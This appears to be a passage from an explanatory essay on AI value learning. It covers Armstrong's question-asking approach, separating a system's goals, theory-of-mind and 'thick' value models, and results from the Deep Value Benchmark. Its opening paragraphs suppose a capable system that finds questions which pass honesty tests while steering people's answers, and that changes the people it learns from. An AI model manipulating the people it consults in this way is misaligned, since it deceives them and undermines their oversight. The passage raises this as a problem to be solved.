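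Armstrong's remedy is to give the system examples of questions that people have labelled as manipulative or honest, and have it prefer questions that resemble the honest ones. It could also ask people whether its new questions seem manipulative. But these labels are answers too, and a sufficiently capable system could predict them. It could also find a question that passed every test of honesty and still produced whichever answer it chose. Armstrong thinks people would then have nothing left to teach the system, and it would have to extend their values by its own judgement, perhaps with an extra layer of caution at the end.

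One reader of *Reward splintering for AI design* suggested separating the part of the system that chooses questions from the part that makes other decisions, so that the two wouldn't share the same goals. This would remove one incentive to steer the answers, though a badly worded question could still influence them by accident. The reader also thought that a system would eventually need some form of corrigibility, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off.

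Asking people early is safer than asking them late, because early on the learner knows less about how they respond and has had less time to change them. But people asked early can answer only about situations they can imagine, and they may not be able to imagine the difficult ones.

### Learning the reason behind a preference

A learner would need fewer answers if it modelled why people want things. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, although he has never seen them avoid one. He infers this from other things they must care about, such as their health. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, a system that only records rewards may infer that she enjoys vaccination. A system that represents her reasons can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and predict what she would think of a new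 treatment.

This could help with the experience machine, which doesn't appear in anyone's records. If someone values their friends for being real people who care about them, a simulation doesn't provide what they value, however pleasant it is. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone smokes because they think smoking is harmless.

Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent values in this richer way, using what they call "thick models of value". Recorded preferences mix a person's values with their addictions, passing fads and the pressure they are under, and these can't be separated using only a ranking of options. A thick model would record what someone considers important and how it fits with their other values, so that a system could distinguish real connection from compulsive scrolling. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge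 that the approach is still mostly theoretical. Whoever builds such a model also has to decide what counts as a value or an addiction.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models pick out the value behind a preference without special help. It showed each model a user's choices between AI tools, in which a value always appeared with the same surface feature. For instance, the user might always choose a tool that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that is fair and uses informal language. The test then swapped the features, and the model had to predict whether the user would choose harm avoidance with informal language or fairness with formal language.

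The nine models followed the value in only 30% of cases. Guessing would have given 50%, so they actively favoured the surface feature. All nine scored below chance, and three other results suggest that the problem isn't easy to fix:

| What the researchers changed | Share of predictions that followed the value |
|---|---|
| 5, 20 or 40 examples of the user's choices | 31%, 30% and 30% |
| Asked the model to reason step by step | 25% |
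| Told the model to follow the deeper value | 33% |

Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. Step-by-step reasoning may have hurt performance because the models' explanations often mentioned the surface features. Results also varied by value, with models following tradition in 51% of cases and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) in 42%.

As with the clicks and smiles in Armstrong's example, more records of the same kind couldn't have settled the matter. A model that guessed formal language was what mattered was consistent with its examples, and some users do care more about style, but this is the guess a value learner most needs to avoid. People who checked the materials could match the options to the intended values and features 98% of the time. However, they already knew which values to look for, so this doesn't show how often they would have inferred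 the value from the examples.

Ashkinaze and colleagues deliberately tested a worst case. In real data, values and surface features sometimes separate, which gives a learner some evidence for telling them apart. The researchers also didn't train the models for the task, and the newest models were from April 2025. Current models are far more capable and might do better, but the larger models in the study scored slightly lower, which is a reason not to assume so.

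The test also didn't allow the response that Armstrong recommends. The models could answer only "Option A" or "Option B", so a model that noticed the conflict couldn't ask the user which feature mattered.
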